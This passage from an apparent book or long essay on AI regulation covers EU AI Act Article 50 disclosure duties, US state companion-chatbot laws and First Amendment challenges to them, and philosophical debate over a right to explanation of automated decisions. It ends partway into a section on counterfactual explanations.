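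Even when a bot falls within the law, a prosecutor has to prove what its owner intended, and the owner can say he never thought about a label. Somebody also has to notice the bot. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends widening the commercial half of the law, partly so that it no longer appears to single out political speech.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who deal with it directly know it is AI. This duty does not depend on anyone's intentions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they offer the system there.

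The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) set out four conditions for the duty to apply.

- The system must be AI. A traditional out-of-office email does not count.
- The provider must intend it to interact with people, meaning that each side can respond to the other. A spam filter does not interact in this sense, and neither does a gate that opens when it recognises a face.
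- The interaction must be direct. If a call-centre worker uses an AI tool to help her answer a customer, the customer is dealing with her.
- There must be a human being on the other side. Programs that only exchange data with other programs are exempt.

The third condition matters for services that combine human and machine work, as Duplex did in 2019. Such a service must disclose the parts that AI produced, unless a human who is the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. Merely having staff who could step in does not exempt a company. But a doctor who checks and signs a chatbot-drafted letter would not need to label it.

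Article 50 also covers content. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them, which is roughly the watermark that Dennett wanted. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone who posts a deepfake privately, for fun, does not have to label it, but the company whose tool made it must still mark it.

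### Which notices are good enough

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it must make explicit that the machine is not human and come no later than the start of the first interaction. The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough in most cases. A chatbot's greeting can include it, and a telephone system can say it aloud. If children may use the system, the notice must be one they can understand.

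The guidelines also list notices that are inadequate by themselves.

| Notice | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|
| A clause in the terms and conditions | Users often don't read it |
| A watermark that only software can detect | The user can't perceive it |
| Calling the system an "assistant" | An assistant could be a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It doesn't tell the user whether this conversation is with AI |
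| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology without explaining what it means for the user |
| A distinctive tone on the telephone | It needs a spoken statement to go with it |

Duplex's opening line in 2018, "I'm Google's automated booking service", would probably pass, because the listener can tell from "automated" that she isn't talking to a person. The line would have failed without that word.

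Riskier conversations are likely to need reminders. The Commission's examples are companions that users may become attached to, systems that give financial, legal or health advice, and systems used by children, elderly people or people with disabilities. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Siri's old evasive answer would not meet this standard. Under the guidelines, providers should also keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing banners that appear too often.

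This approach works badly for a woman with dementia who has a robot pet. The guidelines count robotic companion pets as interactive systems, and the exception for obvious machines does not cover lifelike ones. Because she is vulnerable, reminders are also likely to be necessary, however cruel they may be. The guidelines say that providers should adapt the notice to vulnerable people, which leaves some room to be gentle, but they must still inform her and not just a relative.

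### When a machine may stay silent

A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. It covers a coding tool available only to professional programmers. It also covers a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, if every player can tell that nobody else is taking part. It doesn't cover a helpdesk chatbot on a public website, since users may think that a person wrote the replies. The Commission points out that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognise one when they meet it, and the Turing test experiments support this view.

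The second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. One of the Commission's examples is an AI undercover agent. Human detectives also hide who they are, so a suspect who chats with such an agent loses little protection. But a police force has only a few officers available for undercover work, and it could run thousands of automated conversations at once, many of them with innocent people. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances and include safeguards, but it need not name a particular system. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still disclose that it is AI.

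The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Researchers testing whether people can tell a machine's voice from a human one don't have to disclose the machine, which is sensible because disclosure would ruin the experiment. If the Act had applied at the time, the Zurich team might have claimed this exclusion for its bots on ChangeMyView. The guidelines leave research ethics rules in force, but in the Zurich case the ethics committee's recommendations were not binding.

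A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, which can also investigate on their own initiative.

### Agents that act for somebody else

Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, but under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

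This would have helped the plumber who was sent to an address that doesn't exist, because the caller would have given him a name to put on the bill. He would still have to trust that the name was real, unless the agent carried a credential he could check.

This is the European rule on chatbots and agents that comes closest to the one Pasquale proposed, but its legal basis is weak. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a regulator fined a company because its agent had said "I am an AI system" without naming its user, the company could argue that the Act requires nothing more, and it would have a good chance of winning.

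Taken literally, paragraph 31 also holds agents to a stricter standard than people. Someone who calls a clinic to ask what a test costs doesn't have to give their name, and it is hard to see why they should have to when their agent makes the call. The accountability argument is much stronger when the agent books an appointment or signs a contract, because someone then has to honor the commitment. A court or a later version of the guidelines could reasonably limit the duty to such cases.

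### People who never talk to the machine

Article 50(1) protects only people who interact with a machine directly. The guidelines exclude decision-support systems that run in the background and systems that only passively collect data. The job applicant whose CV a program rejects and the woman with a drone over her garden therefore have no right to a notice under this article.

Two other provisions fill part of this gap. Article 26(11) applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. If they use a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, they must tell those people so. The Act's high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, so the applicant and a rejected borrower would both learn that a machine was involved. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty, until December 2027.

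The high-risk list also has gaps. It covers pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance. If an insurer's program raised a woman's home insurance premium because a drone had recorded a trampoline in her garden, Article 26(11) would not entitle her to a notice, even after it takes effect. She would have to rely on data protection law.

Article 50(3) has applied since August 2026 but covers far fewer systems. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice, or to biometric categorisation, which uses such data to sort people by characteristics like age. The duty applies whether the software works live or on recorded footage. In the Commission's example, an exhibition that photographs visitors' faces to sort them into age groups would need a visible notice at every entrance. The notice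 doesn't have to explain why the organisers want this information, although data protection law may require them to explain it.

Whether people on camera must be notified under Article 50(3) therefore depends on what the software looks for. A shop has to tell customers if its cameras guess their mood, but a drone operator whose software only recognises trampolines doesn't have to tell the people it films. The police are exempt on slightly easier terms than under Article 50(1), because the law only has to permit them to use a system covered by Article 50(3) and need not expressly authorise them to keep it secret.

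### Companion chatbots in the American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Twelve states had passed laws on them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

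The states differ on how often to remind people. The table follows the state entries in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

| Reminders during long conversations | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon (a reminder to take a break) |
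| Hourly, for minors only | Hawaii |

If the first reminder comes only after three hours, a man who talks to his AI companion for two hours every night might never see it, although he is the kind of user who could become attached to the companion. The EU guidelines set no interval, but they call for a notice at the start of each session and further reminders where users may form attachments.

Washington has the broadest rule against chatbots claiming to be human. As Tobey and colleagues explain, providers there must prevent their chatbots from expressly making this claim to any user. Several other states forbid it only when the user is a minor. Such rules matter because a label identifying a chatbot as a machine does little good if the chatbot answers "of course I'm real" when a lonely user asks.

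Most of these laws would not help the receptionist at the hair salon, because all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions, such as playing a character in a video game. Some states have separate laws for ordinary business chatbots. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states that have extended disclosure requirements beyond companion chatbots. Maine's law requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The arguments about deception support a similar rule.

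New York, already one of the twelve states, passed the most recent of these laws on 28 October 2026. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law bans a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. One is any suggestion that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

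This goes well beyond disclosure. A chatbot could remind a boy every hour that it is a machine and still tell him that it had missed him, and New York has decided that the reminder doesn't make up for such statements. Justine Gluck, who also works on the tracker, told reporters that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, "I think that's a great idea" might count as an opinion.

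The law also requires users to identify themselves to some extent. Providers must check everybody's age to know who is under 18, and they must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on an official identity document. The law requires them to delete the data afterwards, but adults who want to talk to a chatbot anonymously will have to trust the company to do so.

Congress could still override the states. President Trump warned them in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were regulating it more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A House draft in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. A rule about what a chatbot tells its users might have survived, since it governs how a company offers a product,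 not how it develops one. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

Neither draft has become law. The House has passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, which Gluck and Fryc say would require chatbots to remind every user every three hours that the chatbot is not human. If it became law, it would extend the three-hour reminder to states that have no chatbot law.

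### A right not to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. New Hampshire, for example, could not force a driver to display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. Lamo and Calo argue that a law requiring bots to label themselves raises the same problem, because it makes the person behind the bot say something she might have left out.

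Their objection rests on the rights of people, not machines. The person who wrote the bot has a right to speak through it, even if she can't predict what it will post next, and other people have a right to read its posts.

Lamo and Calo accept that a state may have good reasons to require disclosure from bots that sell things or campaign in elections. They object to a blanket rule because it would cover far more than the frauds and rigged debates that worry legislators. In one of their examples, a bot finds every mention on Twitter of a famous scene in *Star Wars* and replies that Han Solo shot first. It is hard to name anyone an unlabelled version would harm. They add that with some creative bots, doubt about who is speaking may be part of the message.

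They also worry that enforcing a law meant only for machines could take away people's anonymity. If a platform or a prosecutor accuses a woman of running an unlabelled bot, she may be able to prove that she is human only by revealing who she is. Once every bot carries a label, a company or a foreign government could also use the labels to block them all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that carelessly drafted labelling laws could suppress the voices they are meant to protect while doing little to solve the problem.

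The danger of unmasking people is the most serious of these points, but it depends on how a law works. It arises when officials or platforms have to decide which accounts are bots. The European rule mostly avoids it by regulating the product. An inspector can open a companion chatbot and check whether it discloses that it is a machine, without asking any user for her name. The danger returns when somebody runs her own bot anonymously, since the authorities would have to identify her before they could enforce the rule against her.

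The objection is much weaker when the law applies to companies that sell chatbots. American courts have long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose facts, such as nutrition information on food packaging. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a required commercial disclosure is generally lawful if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. The reasoning is that accurate information helps buyers, and requiring it restricts little of the seller's freedom that the First Amendment exists to protect. A subscription to an AI companion is a commercial product, and the statement that the companion is a machine is plainly factual.

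The closest court ruling concerns prices. New York requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and the National Retail Federation sued. A federal judge upheld the notice under *Zauderer* in October 2025. According to an excerpt on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge reasoned that the law applied only when a shop had set a price that way, so the notice was "necessarily accurate". A chatbot notice is accurate for the same reason, because chatbot laws require it only when there is a chatbot. The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defends the ruling.

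Other courts have been less willing to uphold required disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace the change to 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from anti-abortion pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. Some courts have since treated scientific disagreement about a cancer risk as a controversy too, and have struck down warnings for that reason.

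The change has already affected a case about an AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but he applied a stricter test than *Zauderer* and said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed. If other judges followed him, a state would have to show that a chatbot notice directly served a substantial interest and required no more than necessary. A one-line notice at the start of a conversation ought to pass, since it is hard to think of a less demanding way to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a human.

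Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be making an unstated distinction between disclosures that explain how a product works and those that imply it is harmful. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* discusses a Colorado ruling against a law that made social media companies warn minors about the supposed dangers of their services. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the trade association NetChoice sued New York over similar warnings in November 2026, arguing that the state was using websites as its mouthpieces.

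If that line holds, the chatbot laws contain requirements on both sides of it. Telling a user that her companion is not human states a fact about the product, but telling her to take a break, as Oregon's law requires for minors, is advice about how to live. A company could plausibly object to giving that advice. A legislature that puts both messages into one notice risks having a court strike down the disclosure along with the advice.

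The free-speech objection is strongest against disclosure rules for noncommercial bots. A state that required labels on all political or artistic bots would normally have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. American law may therefore never require disclosure from bots like those on ChangeMyView. The forum's moderators can still ban undisclosed AI, as they had done before the Zurich team arrived, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private moderators.

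## Do people have a right to know why a machine decided as it did?

If a program refuses a woman a loan, Rotenberg's amendment to Asimov's laws would entitle her to know the basis of the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a moral right to know it, and those who think she does give different reasons. Their reasons determine who should receive an explanation and how detailed it has to be.

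### Acting on the rules and correcting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a computer model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide which ones to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had lost colleagues to the dismissals, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

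Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from Bax's question. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put your interests to the people who decide and to pursue them under their rules. It includes having some say in the rules, adjusting your behaviour to them, and getting mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him what crime he is accused of. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, including some private firms, because people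 can hardly do without the goods these firms distribute.

The right Vredenburgh defends would require a bank to state its rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, but not to trace how its program reached a particular result. The bank would also have to give general facts about what helps people satisfy the rules, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay, and provide free help from experts, like the caseworkers who help people through a welfare system. She chose these requirements because a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, while a detailed personal one would cost institutions too much and baffle most of the people who received it.

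The weakest step is the claim that explanations protect the interest better than anything else. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for every one. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with little evidence and no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known what to make of the score. That is true, but it supports giving applicants free lawyers at least as well as it supports giving them explanations.

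An explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and somebody can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that demanding such explanations makes decisions worse in open-ended cases, where the decision-maker has to discover what counts as a good choice. An editor choosing first novels might be an example, since she would probably miss some of the best ones if she had to score every manuscript against published criteria. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself, although legality, fairness or trust can support a duty to explain in particular cases. Their argument seems right about novels, but it has much less force against a benefit office, which applies criteria already written down.

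### What the public is owed

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) begins with the power that computational systems give a few people to shape the lives of many others, who have no such power over them. One of Lazar's examples is COMPAS, a secret program that informs American decisions about holding defendants before trial. The head of the company that owns it could tell the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, which would affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

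Lazar defines governing as settling, applying and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. He argues that good results do not justify governing unless the people who govern also follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern, which in a democracy comes from the citizens. Citizens cannot give or withdraw that authority sensibly unless they can find out whether officials are meeting both conditions, so they need officials who can explain how they decide.

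He illustrates the point with a town that selects a hundred litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. The town did choose him, but you can't tell him from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority.

On Lazar's view, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and a person refused a loan or a visa is owed one partly as a member of that community. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) slightly overstates this in summarising the duty as not about individuals understanding their own outcomes, since Lazar says it is owed to them as well. An agency doesn't have to explain each decision as it makes it, as long as it could if asked, and it can often explain the whole system instead. Lazar wants it to disclose the rules, the data behind them, how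 easily a small change would have reversed the outcome, and who did what. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow all this, but nobody has to explain the model's inner workings.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the public's need to check power to a duty to explain decisions to individual members of the public. Some explanations would help people cheat, and Lazar accepts that officials could give these to elected representatives instead, as an army might do in private. But then a refused applicant might be told only that a suitable person had looked into the matter, which would give the community what it was owed without telling her why she was refused.

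### Consideration and respect

The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl, cited in Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, argue that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes breaches this duty. A parole board member who reads a prisoner's file and weighs it badly has at least considered him. If she adopts a risk score without being able to tell what went into it, she doesn't know whether it reflects his conduct in prison or his sister's postcode. This is a reason against using a system whose workings people cannot follow, even if its scores are usually right.

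A defender of the score could answer that the consideration happened earlier, when the program was designed. Someone who spends a year testing a program and choosing which facts it may use has arguably considered everyone it will judge, though only as a group. That seems enough for parking fines, but a prisoner has more reason to insist that somebody think about him in particular. Even so, a board that fully understood the score but told him nothing would have given him due consideration, so a right to know needs a further justification.

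A right to an explanation may rest on respect for people's autonomy. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *What we informationally owe each other* that access to information is integral to that respect. Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that people need explanations to go on shaping their lives by their own goals. The underlying thought is that people can understand and respond to reasons, so making decisions about them without offering any treats them as objects. Unlike the argument from self-advocacy, this one doesn't depend on the explanation being useful. If a hospital's program turns down a dying man for a drug trial, he may want to know why, even if he will never apply for another.

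The difficulty with the argument from respect is that respectful people often withhold their reasons. A woman who declines a second date doesn't have to explain why, and neither does a voter. A parole board seems different because it asserts authority over a prisoner and expects him to accept the result, while the woman's suitor had no claim on her. So respect supports a duty to explain when the decision-maker demands compliance or controls something the person may be entitled to. This duty is narrower than a general rule against treating anyone in a certain way without giving reasons, and it covers fewer machines.

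### A true explanation with no good reason in it

Bax asked the city to justify its measure and complained that the city could not explain it. A justification, unlike an explanation, has to give grounds for thinking that the decision was right. Gillis and Simons (2019) rank justification above explanation in the title of their paper, *Explanation &lt; Justification*.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated system to compare people's incomes with the benefits they had received and send debt notices to those it calculated had been overpaid. The system estimated fortnightly income by spreading yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The system would divide her yearly income of $26,000 into 26 fortnights of $1,000, including the thirteen in which she had truthfully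 reported no income. It would then send her a debt notice for benefits she had been entitled to.

The government could have given her a complete and true explanation in one line, "we divided your annual income by 26". This would have given her no good reason to think she owed anything, but it would still have been useful, because anyone with seasonal work could see at once what was wrong with the method. Vredenburgh notes that public campaigns did publicize the method, and that people used that information to correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

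This is also why Lazar does not accept a justification in place of an explanation. Some people who received notices may really have been overpaid, and an official could have justified those debts afterwards from payslips. But that justification would have concealed that the system had reached them by a method it should not have used. Lazar adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification.

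A true explanation can also strengthen the party that gives it. Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, makes this point about counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have changed the decision. An immigration service might tell an applicant that she would have got her permit with more money in the bank. She can act on this, but she learns nothing about whether the requirement is fair. Pamuk then imagines a child protection agency that uses a program to tell parents how to lower their risk score. They might have to move house or start mental health treatment, and they could hardly refuse with their child at stake, even if the advice made no sense to them.

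Pamuk would instead have governments justify the whole system, in terms the public can understand and by standards settled through politics. That would help citizens decide whether such a program should exist, but it wouldn't tell a mother whose child is in care what to do this month. She needs both the public justification and advice on her own case, along with someone she can argue with when that advice is absurd.

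### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. They examine a right to an explanation of a specific official decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that the state should act on reasons all its citizens could accept), and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than some alternative to secure what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. A health ministry, for instance, may set a vaccination schedule using statistics that few parents could follow.

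Other remedies can serve people better than an explanation. If an official reconsiders a refused claim from scratch, the claimant may get her money without anyone learning why the program turned her down. An audit of ten thousand decisions can also uncover discrimination that no applicant could detect from her own decision letter.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. This is the least convincing part of their argument. Most prisoners are held lawfully, but prisoners still have a right to ask a court to check. And if only an explanation would reveal the exceptional cases, nobody can pick them out beforehand. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that explaining millions of sound decisions would be wasteful, but a right to an explanation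 on request would avoid most of that waste, since people who are content with a decision seldom ask about it.

### Accuracy first

Suppose one program finds more tumours than another, but doctors can follow only the second program's reasoning. In *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended using the more accurate program. He pointed out that doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing why they worked, and that preferring systems they can explain may leave diseases undiagnosed. He restricted the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes.

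Da Silva similarly argues that firms may sell and doctors may use some medical AI that is not explainable in any strong sense, provided it passes a proper review of safety and effectiveness. Babic and Cohen (2024) also oppose a general requirement of explainability, and would rather people face any loss of accuracy openly.

It is uncertain how much accuracy an explainable system gives up. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several empirical studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. A hospital or agency that wants to use an opaque model should therefore have to show that a simpler one did worse on the same task. London's argument applies only if it did, because otherwise patients would give up an explanation without gaining accuracy.

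Lazar accepts the intuition about medicine but thinks it depends on features that other decisions lack. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients have reason to trust doctors who want them to get better. When a judge detains a man because a program predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody will find out what he would have done if released. He also has little reason to assume that the court and the software company are acting in his interest. A benefit office falls in between. Auditors can check whether it paid people what the law allows, but the office may be under pressure to save money at the claimants' expense.

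Another problem, according to Buijsman, is that an accurate program does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the last word. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a program that was right 86% of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the program disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort.

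These results count against the view that accuracy is all that matters, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation have made little or no difference in such studies, though he cites a few in which explanations designed for the particular task reduced blind reliance on the program. His point doesn't apply when a program acts on its own, as a delivery robot does, so the case for explaining those decisions has to rest on the other arguments.

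### Is there a double standard?

Human decisions can be hard to understand too, and people often make up the reasons for their choices afterwards. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues asked whether demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers was a double standard. If a magistrate can refuse bail with a few sentences of explanation that may not reflect her actual reasons, it seems unfair to reject a program because it is hard to understand.

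Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without reading anyone's mind. Its records can show what procedure an official followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated like cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. An agency that uses a program can answer the same questions about it. On this view, the same standard applies to officials and programs, and agencies fail it more often because of secrecy than because of technical limits. Vredenburgh thinks that programs are easier to explain than officials' decisions, so the requirements for explaining them should be at least as strict.

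Günther and Kasirzadeh went further in their reply, *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), arguing for a double standard under which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. This has consequences for automated transport, among other fields. A mistake that Buijsman mentions shows why their view is plausible. Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. If a human driver said "I saw a traffic light", that would be an adequate reason, because listeners know roughly what people can mistake for one. The same reason explains very little when it comes from the software, and engineers would have to look further into the system to know what else might fool it.

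That supports a stricter standard for what engineers and investigators can find out, but not necessarily for what a passenger is told. If it is inconsistent to ask more of machines than of human decision-makers, that may be a reason to ask more of the humans. Vredenburgh intends her right to explanation to apply to any bureaucracy as opaque as Kafka's, whether or not it uses computers. A benefit office's past failure to explain its refusals is a poor reason to buy software that can't explain them either.

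### Stakes, states and firms

The duty to explain decisions cannot be equally strong for every machine, or it would apply even to vending machines. Vredenburgh proposes that its strength should depend on what the decision distributes.

| What is at stake | What the decision-maker owes |
|---|---|
| Very little | No explanation |
| A serious harm, or something to which people are entitled | Rules that people can understand and follow, which excludes some opaque systems altogether, and a stronger case for free human experts |
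| A valuable benefit for which people compete | A more abstract explanation, so long as it leaves the competitors on an equal footing; AI could give some of the expert help |

She counts American credit as an entitlement and most jobs as benefits, partly because a single employer's refusal usually matters less than a bank's. If the law made banks use a variety of scoring models, one refusal would matter less and a borrower would need a less personal explanation. By the same reasoning, a borrower would need a more personal one if every bank bought the same program, because anyone refused by one bank would then be refused by all of them.

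The difference between a state and a firm matters mainly because states govern and usually have more power over people. Lazar therefore holds states to the strictest standard, but he thinks a company also governs when it polices what people may say on a large platform. The company cannot simply point to the terms its users accepted, because people would lose too much by staying off such services altogether for that to be a reasonable choice. A bakery whose chatbot refuses a customer a discount does not govern anyone, and the customer can go to another bakery.

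Some of the arguments depend heavily on what the affected person can do with an explanation, while others hardly depend on it at all. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation of a refused benefit cannot overturn the refusal if there is no appeal, and that an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should bring one. If a scheme has closed and the money is gone, the argument from self-advocacy gives a refused claimant only a weak claim to an explanation, perhaps as someone who might comment on the next scheme. The argument from respect is unaffected, and so is Lazar's, because voters can still punish the officials responsible.

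### A refused benefit claim

When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, some claimants received refusals citing "failure to cooperate". Vredenburgh quotes a state senator, Vi Simpson, who complained that claimants no longer had a caseworker they could ring to find out which document or signature was missing.

A woman with such a letter needs to know which paper to send. Vredenburgh's general statement of the rules would not tell her, so the caseworker would have to, and this makes the caseworker's role the most important part of Vredenburgh's proposal here. A fresh review is the sort of alternative that supports Karlan and Kugelberg's position, but it would not help her if the second official looked at the same unsigned form and refused her again. The explanation she needs is one sentence long and takes almost no effort to give, since the system must have registered that something was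 missing, so it is hard to see what could justify withholding it.

Decisions are harder to explain when a program has combined hundreds of facts into a score. Buijsman describes an arrangement at a health insurer that a benefit office could copy. A program pays the claims that score well and passes the others to an employee, who decides them without its help. Every refusal then comes from a person who can give reasons for it, even though nobody can fully explain the program.

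This is probably the best practical answer to the conflict between accuracy and explanation, at least for benefits. It requires enough staff to examine the doubtful claims properly, and the program still determines who has to wait. Buijsman thinks nobody needs to contest an approved claim, but a claimant with no savings could lose her flat during a six-week delay. If the program sent one group to the slow queue more often than others, its members would have a right to know why, even if all of them were eventually paid.

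### A robot on the kerb ramp

Suppose a delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp while a woman in a wheelchair is crossing the road, so she cannot get onto the pavement and has to wait among the cars. She first needs the robot to move, and an explanation is no use to her until she is out of the road.

Once she is safe, the part of self-advocacy that involves adjusting to the rules fits her badly. The firm might truthfully tell her that the robot would have noticed her and backed away if she had approached from the left. This counterfactual explanation leaves the adjusting to her, much as Pamuk feared. She has no duty to learn how to be visible to somebody else's machine, but she has a claim to complain and be heard about where the robots wait, because she can't reasonably avoid the pavement.

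The firm might then explain that its robots wait at the lowest point of the kerb until the road is clear. That would be true, but it wouldn't justify the practice, because the kerb is lowered there for wheelchair users like her. The duty of due consideration applies most directly. The robot cannot consider anybody, but somebody chose that waiting place, and either forgot about wheelchair users or thought of them and chose it anyway. She is entitled to know which, because a deliberate choice calls for much more than the correction and apology that an oversight would require.

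In Lazar's view, other residents also have a claim. If a city lets a firm's software decide who gives way on a public pavement, the council should be able to find out what the rule is and who approved it. A good overall record would not be enough. A robot that blocked a ramp only once in a thousand trips might look reliable to the firm, but its failures would keep affecting the same few people.

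## What counts as an explanation, and can machines give true ones?

A bank that accepts it owes refused borrowers an explanation still has to decide what to write in the letter, because several quite different explanations could all be true. A simple invented loan illustrates this.

The bank's program gives each applicant one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, takes away one point for every £1,000 of debt, and adds two points for every year in their current job. Anyone with at least 31 points gets the loan. One woman earns £30,000, owes £9,000 and has been in her job for two years. She scores 30 − 9 + 4 = 25, so the bank refuses her.

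| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Typical spread among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £30,000 | £6,000 |
| Debts | £9,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Score | 25 | 34 | |

With a rule this short, the best explanation is the rule itself, because she could redo the sum and dispute the weights. A bank whose model combines hundreds of facts can't give her a rule this simple, so researchers have developed ways to explain a single decision without describing the whole model.

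### The nearest successful applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, showed how to compute counterfactual explanations, such as telling the permit applicant that she needed more money in the bank. A computer searches for an imaginary applicant who gets the desired result and differs as little as possible from the real one. In symbols, it looks for the x′ that solves

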